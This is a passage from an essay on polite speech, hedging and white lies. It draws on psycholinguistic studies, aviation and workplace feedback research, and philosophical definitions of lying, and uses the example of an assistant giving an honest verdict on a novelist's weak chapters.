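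There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. When Yoon and colleagues dropped presentational utility from the model, Ann's social weight when she had both goals rose from 0.11 to 0.46, and the smaller model still explained 92% of the variation. The utilities also come in different units (log probabilities and hearts), so a weight of 0.36 does not mean that Ann cares about informing three times as much as about pleasing. Participants had only eight phrases to choose from, while a real speaker could have praised a metaphor in the second stanza. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues have since fitted the same model to AI systems in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (2025).

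People favoured "It wasn't terrible" for the worst poems, but the phrase is awkward for anyone who wants to be both polite and honest. Taken literally, it is false of a poem that deserves no hearts, because "terrible" is the word that fits such a poem best. "It wasn't amazing" would have been true. In *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2017) tested an earlier version of the model with a scale of five hearts. That version predicted that speakers with both goals would prefer "It wasn't amazing", but participants chose "It wasn't terrible".

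In a pilot experiment, people who heard either phrase guessed that the work deserved about two hearts out of five, so choosing one phrase over the other made little difference to the information conveyed. An honest assistant can therefore choose the true phrase without being harder to understand. Neither phrase is ideal for work that deserves one heart, since hearers of both guess too high.

### How hearers correct for politeness

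People allow for a speaker's kindness when they know about it. In the earliest of these studies, *Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016), 35 people learned what Bob had said about Ann's cake, or about something else she had done, and whether he had wanted to be honest, nice or mean. They then guessed how many hearts out of five he really thought it deserved.

People took an honest Bob at his word but discounted praise from a nice Bob. The model predicts that they should discount stronger praise more, so a nice Bob's "amazing" should be marked down more than his "okay". Overall, its predictions closely matched people's average guesses. When a nice Bob said "bad", people believed him as fully as they believed an honest Bob. The researchers offer two explanations: there may have been little room for the guesses to go lower, or people may think that being honest is one way of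 being nice.

When a mean Bob called the cake "amazing", people thought it was below average, presumably because they took the remark as sarcasm. The model cannot represent sarcasm and got this case wrong.

People can also infer a speaker's motives when they know his true opinion. In another experiment in the same paper, 45 people learned what Bob thought and what he said, then judged his motives. They considered a truthful "amazing" both honest and nice, and a truthful "terrible" honest and not especially mean. But they were onlookers judging a fictional Bob, and someone hearing this about their own cake might feel differently.

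In both experiments, the participants knew either Bob's motives or his real opinion and had to work out only the other. The novelist has only the words, and must guess both the speaker's motives and their real opinion.

The rest of the conversation can supply some of what a softened remark leaves out. Achimova and colleagues point out that "I find it interesting" probably signals a low opinion of an election result if the other person has just called it amazing, and a high opinion if they have just called it awful. They extended the Rational Speech Act model to such exchanges, and three experiments supported its general predictions. So a novelist who says "I think this is the best thing I've ever written" and hears "It's an interesting start" has reason to suspect that the other person thinks less of it. But "interesting" also lets the other person back away from that judgment if the novelist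 is upset.

### Softening as a loophole

A speaker may hint at something in order to be able to deny it later. In Lee and Pinker's *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, a driver hints at a bribe to a policeman who may or may not be corrupt. A corrupt officer can accept the hint and an honest one can ignore it, and the driver never explicitly offered anything. Lee and Pinker call this plausible deniability, and think people can use it the same way in everyday conversation, where the risks are emotional rather than legal.

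Gotzner and Scontras (2024), in *On the Role of Loopholes in Polite Communication*, examine how people interpret negated adjectives. People tend to hear "not happy" as "sad", but they don't hear "not sad" as "happy". The usual explanation is that speakers politely avoid "sad" because it might hurt someone, and hearers take this into account. Speakers have no such reason to avoid "happy". Gotzner and Scontras add that saying "not happy" also lets the speaker answer a challenge with "I never said that she was sad!"

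Gotzner and Scontras expected the loophole to be largest for subjective words, since people can reasonably disagree about what counts as happy or interesting. They had 60 people rate how subjective the words in 20 pairs of opposites were, and compared the ratings with earlier data from 140 people on how hearers interpret the negated words. The more subjective a positive word was, the more its negation suggested the opposite (a correlation of 0.54). Negative words showed no such pattern. The strength of the link is very uncertain because the study used so few words, but the pattern also appeared when they measured subjectivity by asking whether two people who disagreed could both be right.

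The earlier study didn't show that hearers were thinking about deniability, so in *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals While Managing Social Relationships* (2026) Gotzner and Scontras told participants about the speaker's habits. They ran three preregistered experiments with 60 people each. In the first, one speaker denied what they had hinted at and another stood by it. In the second, one speaker protected other people's feelings and another protected their own image. In the third, one speaker was always positive and another was always negative. Participants rated what each speaker meant by phrases such as "not good", on a scale from "good" to "bad".

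The difference between "not happy" and "not sad" appeared for the speaker who denies their hints but not for the one who stands by them, as the loophole account predicts. The politeness account predicts the difference for the considerate speaker, but it appeared instead for the speaker guarding their own image. Constant positivity or negativity had no clear effect.

The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. In a joint analysis, the estimated difference was 0.31 for the speaker who denied their hints (95% interval 0.01 to 0.61) and 0.07 for the one who stood by them (−0.23 to 0.37). These intervals overlap a lot, so the two speakers may not differ in this respect.

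A much firmer result from the same experiment is that participants were more likely to interpret "not good" as "bad" when the speaker was someone who stood by what they implied. This is more useful for an honest speaker, because it means that such a person can soften a remark and still be understood.

Yoon and colleagues doubt that deniability explains most politeness. People are often most polite to friends, who want the same things they do, and their model produces indirect speech without any conflict between speaker and hearer. They accept that deniability matters more where there is a real conflict. Gotzner and Scontras consider their own results compatible with Yoon and colleagues' model, since it also includes the speaker's wish to look good.

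A speaker's motive for softening a remark matters a good deal to whether the remark is honest. Someone who tells a novelist "It's not quite there yet" may want the novelist to understand that the chapters are weak, or may want to be able to deny having said so. The words are the same in both cases, and the difference appears only when the novelist asks, "So you think they're bad?" A speaker who wanted to be understood will say yes, perhaps gently, and explain why. A speaker who wanted deniability will claim to have meant only that the chapters had room to grow, and a novelist who had understood the hint correctly will now believe something false.

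The novelist has probably asked an old friend that question before and remembers the answer. Someone using an assistant for the first time has no such history and may not think to ask.

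## When does softening hide the message, and what keeps it clear?

When an assistant tells a novelist "The opening is possibly a little slow," the novelist has to work out whether the assistant is unsure or is sure and trying to be nice. The answer affects whether the novelist should start revising or can reasonably get a second opinion first. Doctors, pilots and managers face the same problem when they soften bad news, and researchers have found that their listeners do not all misunderstand it in the same way.

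### When "possibly" sounds like tact

Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and then from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so "possibly" should have meant much the same both times. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then judged whether the doctor had said "possibly" out of doubt or to break the news tactfully.

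For insomnia, 17% heard tact. For deafness, 60% did. These are the average probabilities that participants thought fitted best:

| How they understood "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| As doubt | 57% | 55% |
| As tact | 71% | 74% |
| All participants | 59% | 67% |

Participants who thought the doctor was expressing doubt gave nearly the same estimate for both conditions. Overall, participants rated deafness as more likely because more of them thought the doctor was being tactful about it. But they chose between doubt and tact after giving their estimates, so some may have picked "tact" to justify a high estimate.

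A doctor who is unsure can therefore frighten a patient by saying so. Bonnefon and Villejoubert warn that patients who overestimate the risk of a side effect may choose the wrong treatment. An assistant could similarly alarm the novelist by saying that publishers "might possibly" turn the book down. Even if the assistant meant only that it couldn't predict what publishers would do, a nervous novelist may hear a polite way of saying that they will certainly reject it.

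The word "some" can also be unclear when it softens bad news. Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, asked 53 students to imagine that they had written a poem for a small club and that another member had told them how people received it. When the member said that some people loved the poem, 83% of the students ruled out that everyone loved it, but when the member said that some people hated it, only 58% ruled out that everyone hated it. A second experiment with 120 students suggested that the listener's own feelings have to be involved. "Some people hated the chili" came closer to meaning "all" when the listener had cooked it, but its meaning barely changed when a restaurant had. The evidence for that difference was borderline (p = 0.05).

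In *Processing Scalar Inferences in Face-Threatening Contexts* (2011), Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney found the same pattern for a speech. People who thought everyone might have hated the speech took longer to answer. The researchers concluded that politeness makes a sentence harder to interpret.

Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018) disagree in *Believing What You're Told*, pointing out that the students had to say what they believed about the audience, not what they thought the speaker meant. A listener can understand that a friend means "not everyone hated it" and still not believe the friend. When Mazzarella and colleagues showed the remark and the question separately, participants spent the extra time on the question.

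If they are right, softening harms a speaker's credibility more than their clarity. That could be worse for the novelist, who may then doubt the assistant even when it sincerely says that the descriptions are good. In another of the 2009 studies, people judged it dishonest to say "some" while knowing that it was "all", even when they also thought it was nice.

Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys conclude in *The risk of polite misunderstandings* (2011) that confusion about what a polite speaker means can be useful when little is at stake but dangerous when a lot is. Yet people are most polite about sensitive matters, where the stakes are often high. One remedy they consider is training people to be more assertive. Another, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings*, is teaching people to recognise the tone of voice that signals politeness, though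 this wouldn't help someone reading an assistant's typed reply.

### A warning in the cockpit

Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington in freezing weather on 13 January 1982, and the crew had not switched on the engines' anti-icing system. AVweb's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Transcript Air Florida flight 90* includes most of what the pilots said in the last two minutes. About half a minute before the plane reached the speed at which a crew normally has to commit to taking off, the first officer noticed something odd, apparently on an engine instrument. "That don't seem right, does it?" he asked, then said it wasn't right. The captain said it was. "Naw, I don't think that's right," the first officer answered. "Ah, maybe it is." Thirteen seconds later he said he didn't know. The plane hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 74 of the 79 people on board and four on the ground.

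The first officer was fairly blunt at first, although people often cite this crash as an example of excessive politeness. His warning had two other weaknesses. He never told the captain to stop, so the captain had to work out what the strange reading meant while the plane was speeding up. He also said "maybe it is", which could have meant either that he had changed his mind or that he was deferring to the captain, who had no time to find out which.

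Goguen, Linde and Murphy studied Flight 90 and seven other accidents for NASA in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents* (1986). They rated how "mitigated", or softened, each remark was. "Close the window" counts as direct, "Would you close the window?" as mitigated, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" as highly mitigated. Six airline professionals rated a sample of the remarks and agreed with the researchers 80% of the time, which only just met the standard the researchers had set.

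Junior crew members softened their requests more than captains did, and everyone spoke more directly once the whole crew had recognised an emergency. The more important findings concern what happened next:

- Among 266 remarks that raised a new topic, the ones that nobody took up were more mitigated on average (p = 0.006).
- Among 62 proposals for action, the ones that the captain did not approve were more mitigated on average (p = 0.008).

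Goguen and colleagues suggest that training crews to speak more directly may help. Their results are consistent with that but don't establish it. A first officer is likely to soften a suggestion when he is unsure of it, so the captain may have ignored it because the suggestion itself was weak. The statistical tests also treat remarks as independent evidence, although only 25 people made them. Every flight in the study crashed, so it can't show how often a softened warning works. Other researchers have found that crews with good safety performance also soften their speech.

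The finding about emergencies worries me because crews became direct once they all knew they were in trouble, which doesn't help the one person who notices the trouble first. An assistant that thinks the novelist would be making a mistake by resigning is in that person's position, because the novelist doesn't yet know there is a problem.

### Managers who think they were clear

A manager may not find out until the next appraisal whether an employee has understood her, whereas pilots find out quickly. INSEAD Knowledge's *How managers self sabotage when giving negative feedback* gives the example of a manager whose employee keeps missing deadlines. She tells him that she is pleased with his progress and would like him to work on his time management. She believes she has told him that his lateness is hurting the whole department and that "Meeting deadlines is not optional." He leaves thinking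 that he is doing well apart from a few small things.

Schaerer, Kern and colleagues (2018) argue in *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals* that many managers who sugarcoat feedback don't realise they are doing it, though people usually assume it is deliberate. They attribute this to the illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how well other people can read one's thoughts. A manager who is annoyed about missed deadlines feels the annoyance so strongly that it seems obvious, and so makes less effort to express it.

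In one of their studies, 566 employees of a multinational nonprofit said how well they thought they had done in a recent appraisal, and 173 managers predicted what the employees would say. The employees thought they had done better than the managers predicted, and the gap was wider when the feedback was more negative. The full paper reports six studies with 1,883 people. The researchers also combined 11 of their own unpublished studies and found a moderate average effect (d = 0.43, a little under half a standard deviation). Including unpublished studies is reassuring because researchers who wanted to exaggerate an effect would leave out disappointing results.

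The gap was surprisingly easy to close. Schaerer and Swaab (2019), in *Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it?*, describe a role-play in which 117 business students gave appraisals. The gap disappeared among those who were warned that the employee would probably not see the evaluation as they did. In other studies, it helped when the employee asked for the most accurate feedback possible, or when the manager could earn $10 if the employee correctly guessed their rating. These were mostly one-off exercises with strangers, and a manager who has to work with someone for years may find the gap harder to close.

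Feedback can also be inflated outright. In *Gendered White Lies* (2021), Lily Jampol and Vivian Zayas asked people to grade weak essays without knowing who had written them, and then to give feedback to the writers, named Andrew and Sarah. The graders raised their assessment of Sarah's essay but left Andrew's roughly where it was. In another study, people who read an especially kind and untruthful appraisal tended to guess that the employee was a woman. The graders in the first study had already recorded a lower opinion of Sarah's essay, so reminding them to be clearer would not address the whole problem. Sarah also can't correct for the kindness unless she knows she is getting more of it than Andrew.

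The patients and the employees made opposite mistakes. Many patients took "possibly" as tact and concluded that the doctor was more certain than the word suggests. The employees took mild criticism more or less literally and missed how serious it was. In both cases, hearers couldn't tell from the words alone whether they expressed uncertainty, a small fault or kindness, so they could easily allow for too much politeness or too little. A speaker can't fix this by hedging a bit more or less. It helps more to express kindness in some other way and keep words like "possibly" for real doubt.

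### Sorry, but certain

People sometimes soften a message without being told to. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, Clelland and Haigh (2023) had 200 people play a medical specialist and write a letter about a serious diagnosis, either to the patient or to the patient's family doctor. About half were told that the diagnosis was certain, and the rest that it was uncertain.

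The researchers expected letters to patients to contain more hedges such as "possibly", but the difference was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Writers hedged mainly when they were unsure, using an average of 5.6 hedges per letter, compared with 3.0 when they were certain. To be kind, they used phrases such as "unfortunately" and "I'm sorry", which appeared about three times as often in letters to patients. These efforts to be kind made no difference to how a second group of people understood the message.

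"I'm sorry, the story barely moves" is therefore a better model for the assistant than "The story possibly moves a little slowly." The apology shows concern for the novelist without weakening the verdict. Such phrasing takes some work, though. People writing a letter to tell a patient about an uncertain diagnosis spent over two minutes longer on it than people writing to the family doctor.

The result may not hold for every kind of bad news. The writers were not doctors, and giving a diagnosis differs from criticizing someone's work. When people choose from a list of probability words instead of writing freely, some do soften the truth. Clelland and Haigh cite Sirota and Juanchich's *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* (2015), in which about 42% of participants said they had chosen their word partly out of tact or caution. They chose less certain words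 than participants who only wanted to inform.

### Criticism with high standards

Saying sorry softens the news, but it doesn't explain why the speaker is criticising. A writer may suspect that a critic is prejudiced or has decided they lack ability. Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross studied this suspicion in *The Mentor's Dilemma* (1999). Black and white students at Stanford wrote essays, attached their photographs and got critical comments back. Some received only the criticism, some also received general praise, and others received the criticism with a statement that the reviewer was applying high standards and believed the student could meet them. This last combination is now known as wise feedback.

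Black students who received only criticism were more likely than white students to think the reviewer was biased, and they were less motivated to revise. General praise helped somewhat, but the statement about standards and ability helped much more, and the reviewer did not have to weaken the criticism.

David Yeager and colleagues tested the idea in schools in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014). Teachers marked essays by 44 seventh-graders, about half of them Black and half white, and the researchers attached one of two handwritten notes at random. One note said that the comments were meant as feedback. The other said that the teacher had very high expectations and knew that the pupil could reach them. About 17% of Black pupils chose to revise their essay after the plain note, compared with about 70% after the high-expectations note. Among white pupils, the figures were roughly 60%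 and nearly 90%.

Those are very large effects for one sentence, and each group had only around 11 pupils, so a single pupil changes a group's result by nine percentage points. A second study with another class found that the note also improved the quality of revised essays, which makes a fluke less likely, but I expect the effect to be smaller in most other settings. The effect was strongest among Black pupils who distrusted their school, so a novelist with no particular reason to distrust the assistant may gain much less.

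A teacher who has taught a pupil for months may well be able to say "I know that you can reach them" honestly. An assistant that has seen three chapters usually can't, because it doesn't know whether the novelist can write a publishable book. Saying it anyway would replace false praise of the chapters with false praise of the author. The assistant can still say something narrower if it is true, such as "Someone who can describe a harbour this precisely can learn to listen to how people talk." It can also explain its standard by saying, "I'm comparing this with novels that publishers buy, since you're planning to live on it."

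### Sounding open to the other side

The novelist may also disagree with the verdict. In *Conversational Receptiveness* (2020), Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues studied how to keep such disagreements civil. They had people rate replies to opposing political views, and trained a program to find the wording that made a writer seem willing to engage. Writers seemed more willing when they acknowledged the other view ("I understand that..."), pointed out agreement, hedged, or used positive wording. Flat contradictions and a lecturing "because" or "therefore" made them seem less willing.

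Government executives whose language scored higher for receptiveness made a better impression on partners who disagreed with them, although the executives' own ratings of how receptive they had been were a poor guide. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively attracted fewer personal attacks. Both findings are correlations, but the researchers also ran an experiment in which they taught people to write receptively. Readers who disagreed with those people found their messages more persuasive and were more willing to work with them.

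Most of the recipe suits an honest assistant. "You've wanted to do this for years, and I agree that the setting is the best part" is receptive and may be entirely true. The advice to hedge is riskier. In an argument about policing, "I think some of these laws might do harm" shows an opponent that the writer accepts disagreement, but in a reply to "Is it good?", the same "might" can hide the answer. The studies measured how people felt about the writer and how persuasive they found the message, and neither shows that readers knew exactly what the writer thought. I would hedge the parts that the novelist could reasonably dispute, such as whether a slow opening suits the genre, and state the rest plainly.

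### Does the feedback sandwich work?

Many managers learn to put criticism between two pieces of praise, but the evidence for this "sandwich" is thin and mixed. In *Feedback sandwiches affect perceptions but not performance* (2013), Jay Parkes and colleagues found that health-profession students thought sandwiches helped them, but their work did not improve. In a simulated office task, Amy Henley and Florence DiGennaro Reed (2015) found that correction followed by praise worked better than the sandwich. Jakub Procházka and colleagues, however, reported in *Sandwich feedback* (2020) that the method was effective.

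Whether praise comes before or after criticism probably matters less than whether the praise is useful. If a manager praises everyone before criticising them, employees learn to ignore the praise and wait for the criticism. Those who don't know the routine may take two compliments and one complaint as a good review. Praise avoids both problems when it tells the person something they can use. For example, "Keep the descriptions" helps a novelist who is about to cut half a chapter, wherever it comes in the reply.

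### A clearer answer for the novelist

Here is a muddled reply to "Is it good?":

> There's so much to love here! Your descriptions are wonderfully vivid. Some readers might possibly find the opening a little slow, and it could be worth looking at the dialogue at some point. But every writer's journey is different, and this is a really promising start. Good luck with the big leap!

Almost every sentence in the reply could be defended as true, but the novelist would probably resign after reading it. "Some readers" hides the assistant's own opinion. "Might possibly" and "a little" suggest doubt about a fault the assistant is sure of, and "at some point" makes the dialogue sound optional. The final sentence is written as if the resignation were settled. The reply doesn't mention the assistant's only real uncertainty, which is how the book will turn out.

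This version moves the hedge there and says the rest plainly:

> My answer is not yet, and I'm sorry, because I know you were hoping for a yes. The story barely moves in these chapters, and the characters all sound alike. I'm judging them against novels that publishers buy, since you're planning to live on your writing. Your descriptions of places are vivid, and I'd keep them. I can't tell from three chapters how good the finished book could be, but I wouldn't give up a salary on the strength of these. That's your decision, of course. If you'd like to work on the voices first, you could pick a scene where two people want different things, and we can rewrite it so that a reader could tell them apart without the names.

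## Is a polite untruth a lie?

The clearer reply to the novelist includes the words "I'm sorry", which people write in rejection letters without feeling much sorrow. Hardly anyone would call them liars, but most people would call it a lie to tell the novelist that weak chapters are wonderful. Many polite remarks fall between these two cases, and philosophers disagree about which are lies. A remark can be forgivable and still be a lie, so whether a kind lie is wrong is a separate question.

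### With or without an intention to deceive

The rough definition of lying used so far is asserting something one believes false in order to make the hearer believe it. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), under which the statement doesn't have to be false. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. Similarly, an assistant that thinks the chapters are weak but calls them ready for literary agents has lied even if an agent later accepts them. A lie also doesn't have to be believed, so the assistant has still lied if the novelist shrugs off the compliment.

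The main dispute is whether a lie requires an intention to deceive. Proops and Sorensen, in *De-stigmatizing the Exegetical Attribution of Lies*, trace it to Augustine and Aquinas. Augustine came to think that jokes are not lies, because a joker doesn't mean to deceive anyone. Aquinas thought that lies normally aim at deception but don't have to, just as an archer can shoot an arrow without aiming at a target.

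The philosopher Thomas Carson supports Aquinas's side with a modern example. A professor catches a student copying in an exam. The student knows that the dean punishes cheats only if they confess in writing, so he tells the dean that he didn't cheat. He doesn't expect the dean to believe him and may even enjoy that the dean knows the truth. Carson still considers this a lie.

A definition of lying that doesn't require an intention to deceive needs another way to tell a lie from a joke or a line in a play. Carson says that a liar warrants the truth of the statement. To warrant it is to guarantee, usually without saying so, that it is true, and so to invite the hearer to rely on it. Jennifer Saul uses the same idea in a simpler definition: people lie if they say something they believe is false while believing they are in a setting where speakers give that guarantee.

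Don Fallis first proposed that people lie when they break Grice's rule against saying what they believe to be false, while believing that the rule is in force. But Shakespeare's Mark Antony breaks the rule when he calls Brutus an honourable man, and he isn't lying, because he wants the crowd to understand the opposite. Fallis therefore revised the definition so that a liar must intend to communicate something false by saying it. Andreas Stokke holds that liars propose to make something they believe to be false "common ground", which is what everyone accepts for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they privately believe it.

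Warranting is probably the most useful of these ideas for AI assistants, because it is fairly easy to say whether a user who asks "Is it good?" is entitled to rely on the answer, even though it is hard to say what a language model intends.

### From "Dear Sir" to "ready for agents"

"Dear Sir" is not a lie on any of these accounts, even when the writer dislikes the recipient, because, like "Hello", it doesn't state anything.

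"I'm fine, thanks" is a statement, but someone with toothache who says it to a cashier is only returning a greeting. They don't intend the cashier to form a belief about their health, and they don't guarantee anything. Stokke's definition has more trouble with this case, because the two people carry on as if the customer were fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty with two party guests who discuss "the man drinking a martini" although both know he isn't drinking one. They accept the falsehood because it is convenient, and it seems odd to call that lying. If a dentist asks the same customer how they are feeling, the same answer is a lie on every account.

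It makes sense to judge whether an exclamation such as "How interesting!" is a lie by how the speaker uses it. Said to an acquaintance describing a holiday, it means little more than "Go on," but said to a researcher who has asked whether a result is worth publishing, it is an assessment of the result. Some philosophers instead hold that exclamations are not statements, so nobody can lie with one. On that view, someone who disliked a novel could lie by saying "This novel is wonderful" but not by saying "What a wonderful novel!"

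"I love the gift" is usually a lie if the speaker dislikes the gift. The giver wants to know whether the speaker likes it, and the speaker wants the giver to believe so. The case is less clear at an office party where everyone praises every mug, because people there may not take the praise as evidence of what the speaker thinks.

Telling a user "Your novel is ready for agents" to encourage them is a lie by every definition if the assistant thinks the novel is weak. One version of Carson's definition also covers false statements that the speaker neither believes nor disbelieves. Under that version, an assistant that called the novel ready without having formed an opinion about what agents want would be lying if the novel wasn't ready. The traditional definition doesn't cover this case, which is likely when an assistant has seen only three chapters.

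The definitions differ mostly in cases where the hearer already knows the truth. Suppose a host catches a guest feeding the casserole to the dog, and the guest says "It was delicious!" The guest can't hope to be believed, so this isn't a lie on the traditional definition, but it may be one on Stokke's. It is unclear whether it is a lie on Carson's, because it is hard to guarantee the truth of something that both people know is false. Critics raise the same objection to his example of the cheating student. This dispute matters less for the novelist, who doesn't already know the truth.

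### Kant's defence of courtesies

Immanuel Kant is famous for condemning all lies, but he wrote in the *Anthropology* that bows, compliments and warm assurances of friendship "do not deceive because everyone knows how they should be taken". He also believed that a little pretence makes society possible. *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology* (Cohen, 2008) discusses Kant's thought experiment about rational beings on another planet who, unlike humans, can think only aloud. Kant doubted that they could live together in peace unless they were as pure as angels.

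Gregory explains the distinction behind this remark in *Kant’s Duty to Make Virtue Widely Loved*. For Kant, an illusion persists after people discover that it isn't real, but a deception does not. Painted figures still seem to walk about after the viewer has recognised them as paint, while a lifelike statue stops fooling people once they see that it is a statue. "Dear Sir" is an illusion in this sense, since a letter remains courteous even though the reader knows that the writer isn't fond of them. "Your novel is ready for agents" is more like the statue, because it is worth very little to the novelist once they learn that the speaker says it to everyone.

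Terkourafi (2023), in *A Speech-Act Theoretic Analysis of White (Prosocial) Lies*, applies a similar test to white lies. A malicious lie fails if the hearer recognises it, but a white lie can still succeed because the hearer may conclude that the speaker cared enough to say something nice. One reviewer gave a counterexample in which a woman asks her partner whether he likes her haircut. He mumbles "Yes", but she sees that he doesn't mean it, and this hurts her more than criticism would have. Terkourafi replies that the woman is hurt because she recognises his answer as politeness, which treats her like a stranger. That explains her reaction, but it also means that she wanted his opinion and didn't get it.

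Terkourafi also notices that people who tell white lies usually deny it when challenged, because admitting the lie would undo the kindness. This separates white lies from mere courtesies, since nobody who writes "Dear Sir" would insist that the recipient is really dear to them. But someone who says they love a gift and is asked "Do you really love it?" will probably answer "Of course I do!" Even if the first remark was only a formula, the answer explicitly guarantees that it is true, so the answer is a lie if the speaker hates the gift.

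Kant's defence depends on everyone understanding the convention. "Madam is not at home" can be an accepted way for a servant to tell a visitor that she doesn't want to see anyone, but the servant has to believe that the visitor will understand it that way. A visitor who doesn't know the convention may come back an hour later. The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Terkourafi quotes, makes the same exception for people unfamiliar with the language. A first-time novelist may likewise not know how people in publishing use the word "promising".

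The defence also fails when the hearer relies on the words for information. A novelist may know that people flatter writers and still ask "Is it good?" to find out. If they quit their job because of the answer, they took it as an assessment rather than a courtesy.

In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant asks whether an untruth told from mere politeness is a lie, and remarks that it deceives no one. He then imagines an author who asks a reader for an opinion of his work. The reader could avoid the question with a joke, but few people can think of one in time, and the author will take any hesitation as an insult. Kant asks whether the reader may say what the author wants to hear, but doesn't answer. A reply on AskPhilosophers takes this as a sign that he wasn't convinced such flattery was forbidden. Gregory reports that Kant, in his lectures, suggested keeping quiet or changing the subject.

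Kant's later definition of lying makes it harder to defend courtesies on the grounds that they deceive nobody. In an essay of 1797, he defined a lie simply as an intentionally untrue declaration to another person. Proops and Sorensen interpret this as a late move from Augustine's view to Aquinas's, while Bacin (2022), in *Lying, Deception, and Dishonesty*, argues that deception is not the defining feature of lying for Kant. On either reading, a defender of courtesies would also have to argue that they don't declare what the speaker thinks. That is plausible for "Your obedient servant", but someone who answers "Is it good?" does declare an opinion.

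### What ordinary people call a lie

The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay argued in 1981 that the everyday word "lie" has no strict set of conditions. A typical lie is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. Remarks that lack one of these features are poorer examples of a lie. Coleman and Kay thought that a falsehood required by politeness was not really a lie if the hearer knew it was false.

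Terkourafi describes a study in which Bryant (2008) used interviews and focus groups to ask people about white lies. Participants called "real" lies malicious, serious and self-serving, and white lies harmless and altruistic. They also described white lies as half-truths or "bending the truth", so their category was wider than a philosopher's and might include praise that is true but selective.

The participants called cases that fitted neither description "gray" lies. In one example, a vegetarian who has just eaten a meal asks a friend whether it contained meat. It did, but the friend says no because the truth could now only upset the vegetarian. The motive is kind, but the matter isn't trivial. False praise for the novelist is similar, except that the truth could still help because the novelist hasn't resigned yet.

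People also use the term "white lie" more broadly than their own descriptions of it suggest. Over two weeks, 24 students recorded 322 white lies they had told, and by one way of counting, about three quarters of these served the student who told them. In another study, people rated only 38.5% of their own statements in casual conversation as completely honest. Terkourafi infers that about two thirds of everyday conversation involves some degree of falsehood. That seems too strong, because people might also rate a true statement as less than completely honest if it left something out.

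### True praise that misleads

Suppose the novelist asks "Is it ready for agents?" and the assistant replies, "Agents love vivid descriptions, and yours are very vivid." Both statements may be true, but together they suggest that the answer is yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about a couple. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him the night before.

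On the traditional definition, Mary hasn't lied, because she believes what she said. Jörg Meibauer, however, counts a deliberately false implicature as a lie. Experiments on what ordinary people think have had mixed results. Weissman and Terkourafi (2018) found support for separating false implicatures from lies, but other studies suggest that people's judgements don't follow the distinction between stated and implied content very closely. A novelist who gave up a salary because an assistant implied their book was ready might not accept the defence that the assistant never said so.

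The distinction between lying and misleading is still useful because they need different corrections. An assistant can correct misleading praise of a story by adding "but the story isn't ready yet", whereas it has to take back a lie. It can also mislead without anything resembling an aim to do so.

### Leaving things out

A speaker who stays silent makes no statement, so "lies of omission" are not lies on the traditional definition unless the silence has an agreed meaning. In a Californian case from 1987, a prospective juror kept quiet and didn't raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as answering no and found him guilty of perjury. If the novelist says "List every serious problem, and if there are none I'll send it off tonight", an assistant that lists nothing has likewise answered that there are none.

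In other cases it matters whether the hearer ends up ignorant or mistaken. An assistant that openly declines to give a verdict leaves the novelist ignorant, while one that discusses only the descriptions may leave them mistaken about the plot. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* classes deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the other person to a false conclusion.

Kant made a similar distinction in a letter to Maria von Herbert, which *Duty and Desolation* quotes. A reticent person says only true things but not the whole truth, while a dishonest person says things they know are false. On this view the reticent person isn't lying, though the hearer may still have drawn a false conclusion.

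### Four kinds of polite remark

These examples all answer the question "Is it ready for agents?" from a novelist whose chapters are weak.

| Kind of remark | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Both people know that the words carry no information about the matter | "Thank you for sharing this." |
| Softened truth | The speaker gives their real opinion gently, and the hearer can tell what it is | "I'm sorry, but it isn't ready yet." |
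| Misleading | The speaker believes every sentence, but the hearer forms a false belief | "Agents love vivid descriptions, and yours are very vivid." |
| Lie | The speaker states something they believe false, and the hearer is entitled to rely on it | "Yes, it's ready." |

Whether a polite phrase misleads can depend on who hears it. "It's a promising start" may be a convention between two editors who say it about every manuscript, but it can mislead a beginner who has never heard them say it.

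## Is it wrong to tell a white lie?

Many philosophers have thought that it is sometimes right to lie. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates calls some lies useful against enemies or for preventing evils. MacIntyre's *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers* (1994) describes a long tradition that appeals to this passage, including Clement of Alexandria, who thought Christians could tell untruths to protect their community from persecutors. But a novelist who asks a friend "Is it good?" is neither an enemy nor a persecutor, so a kind lie to the novelist needs a different justification.

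Two novelists each show weak chapters to a friend, who could lie and call them wonderful. One writes on Sundays for pleasure and has no plans for the chapters, while the other is about to quit a job to write. The praise would be a white lie in the strict sense only if told to the Sunday writer, and philosophers disagree mostly about that case. Few of the usual defences of kind lies cover the second novelist.

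### Kant's strict view

Kant classes lying as a violation of a duty to oneself, which may seem odd when somebody else is being deceived. His argument in the *Metaphysics of Morals* is roughly this:

1. The natural purpose of speech is to communicate what the speaker thinks.
2. People who deliberately declare what they don't think use speech against its purpose, and so throw away their own dignity.
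3. A good motive doesn't change this. Kant says that a lie told out of good nature, or even for a really good end, is still wrong because of its form.
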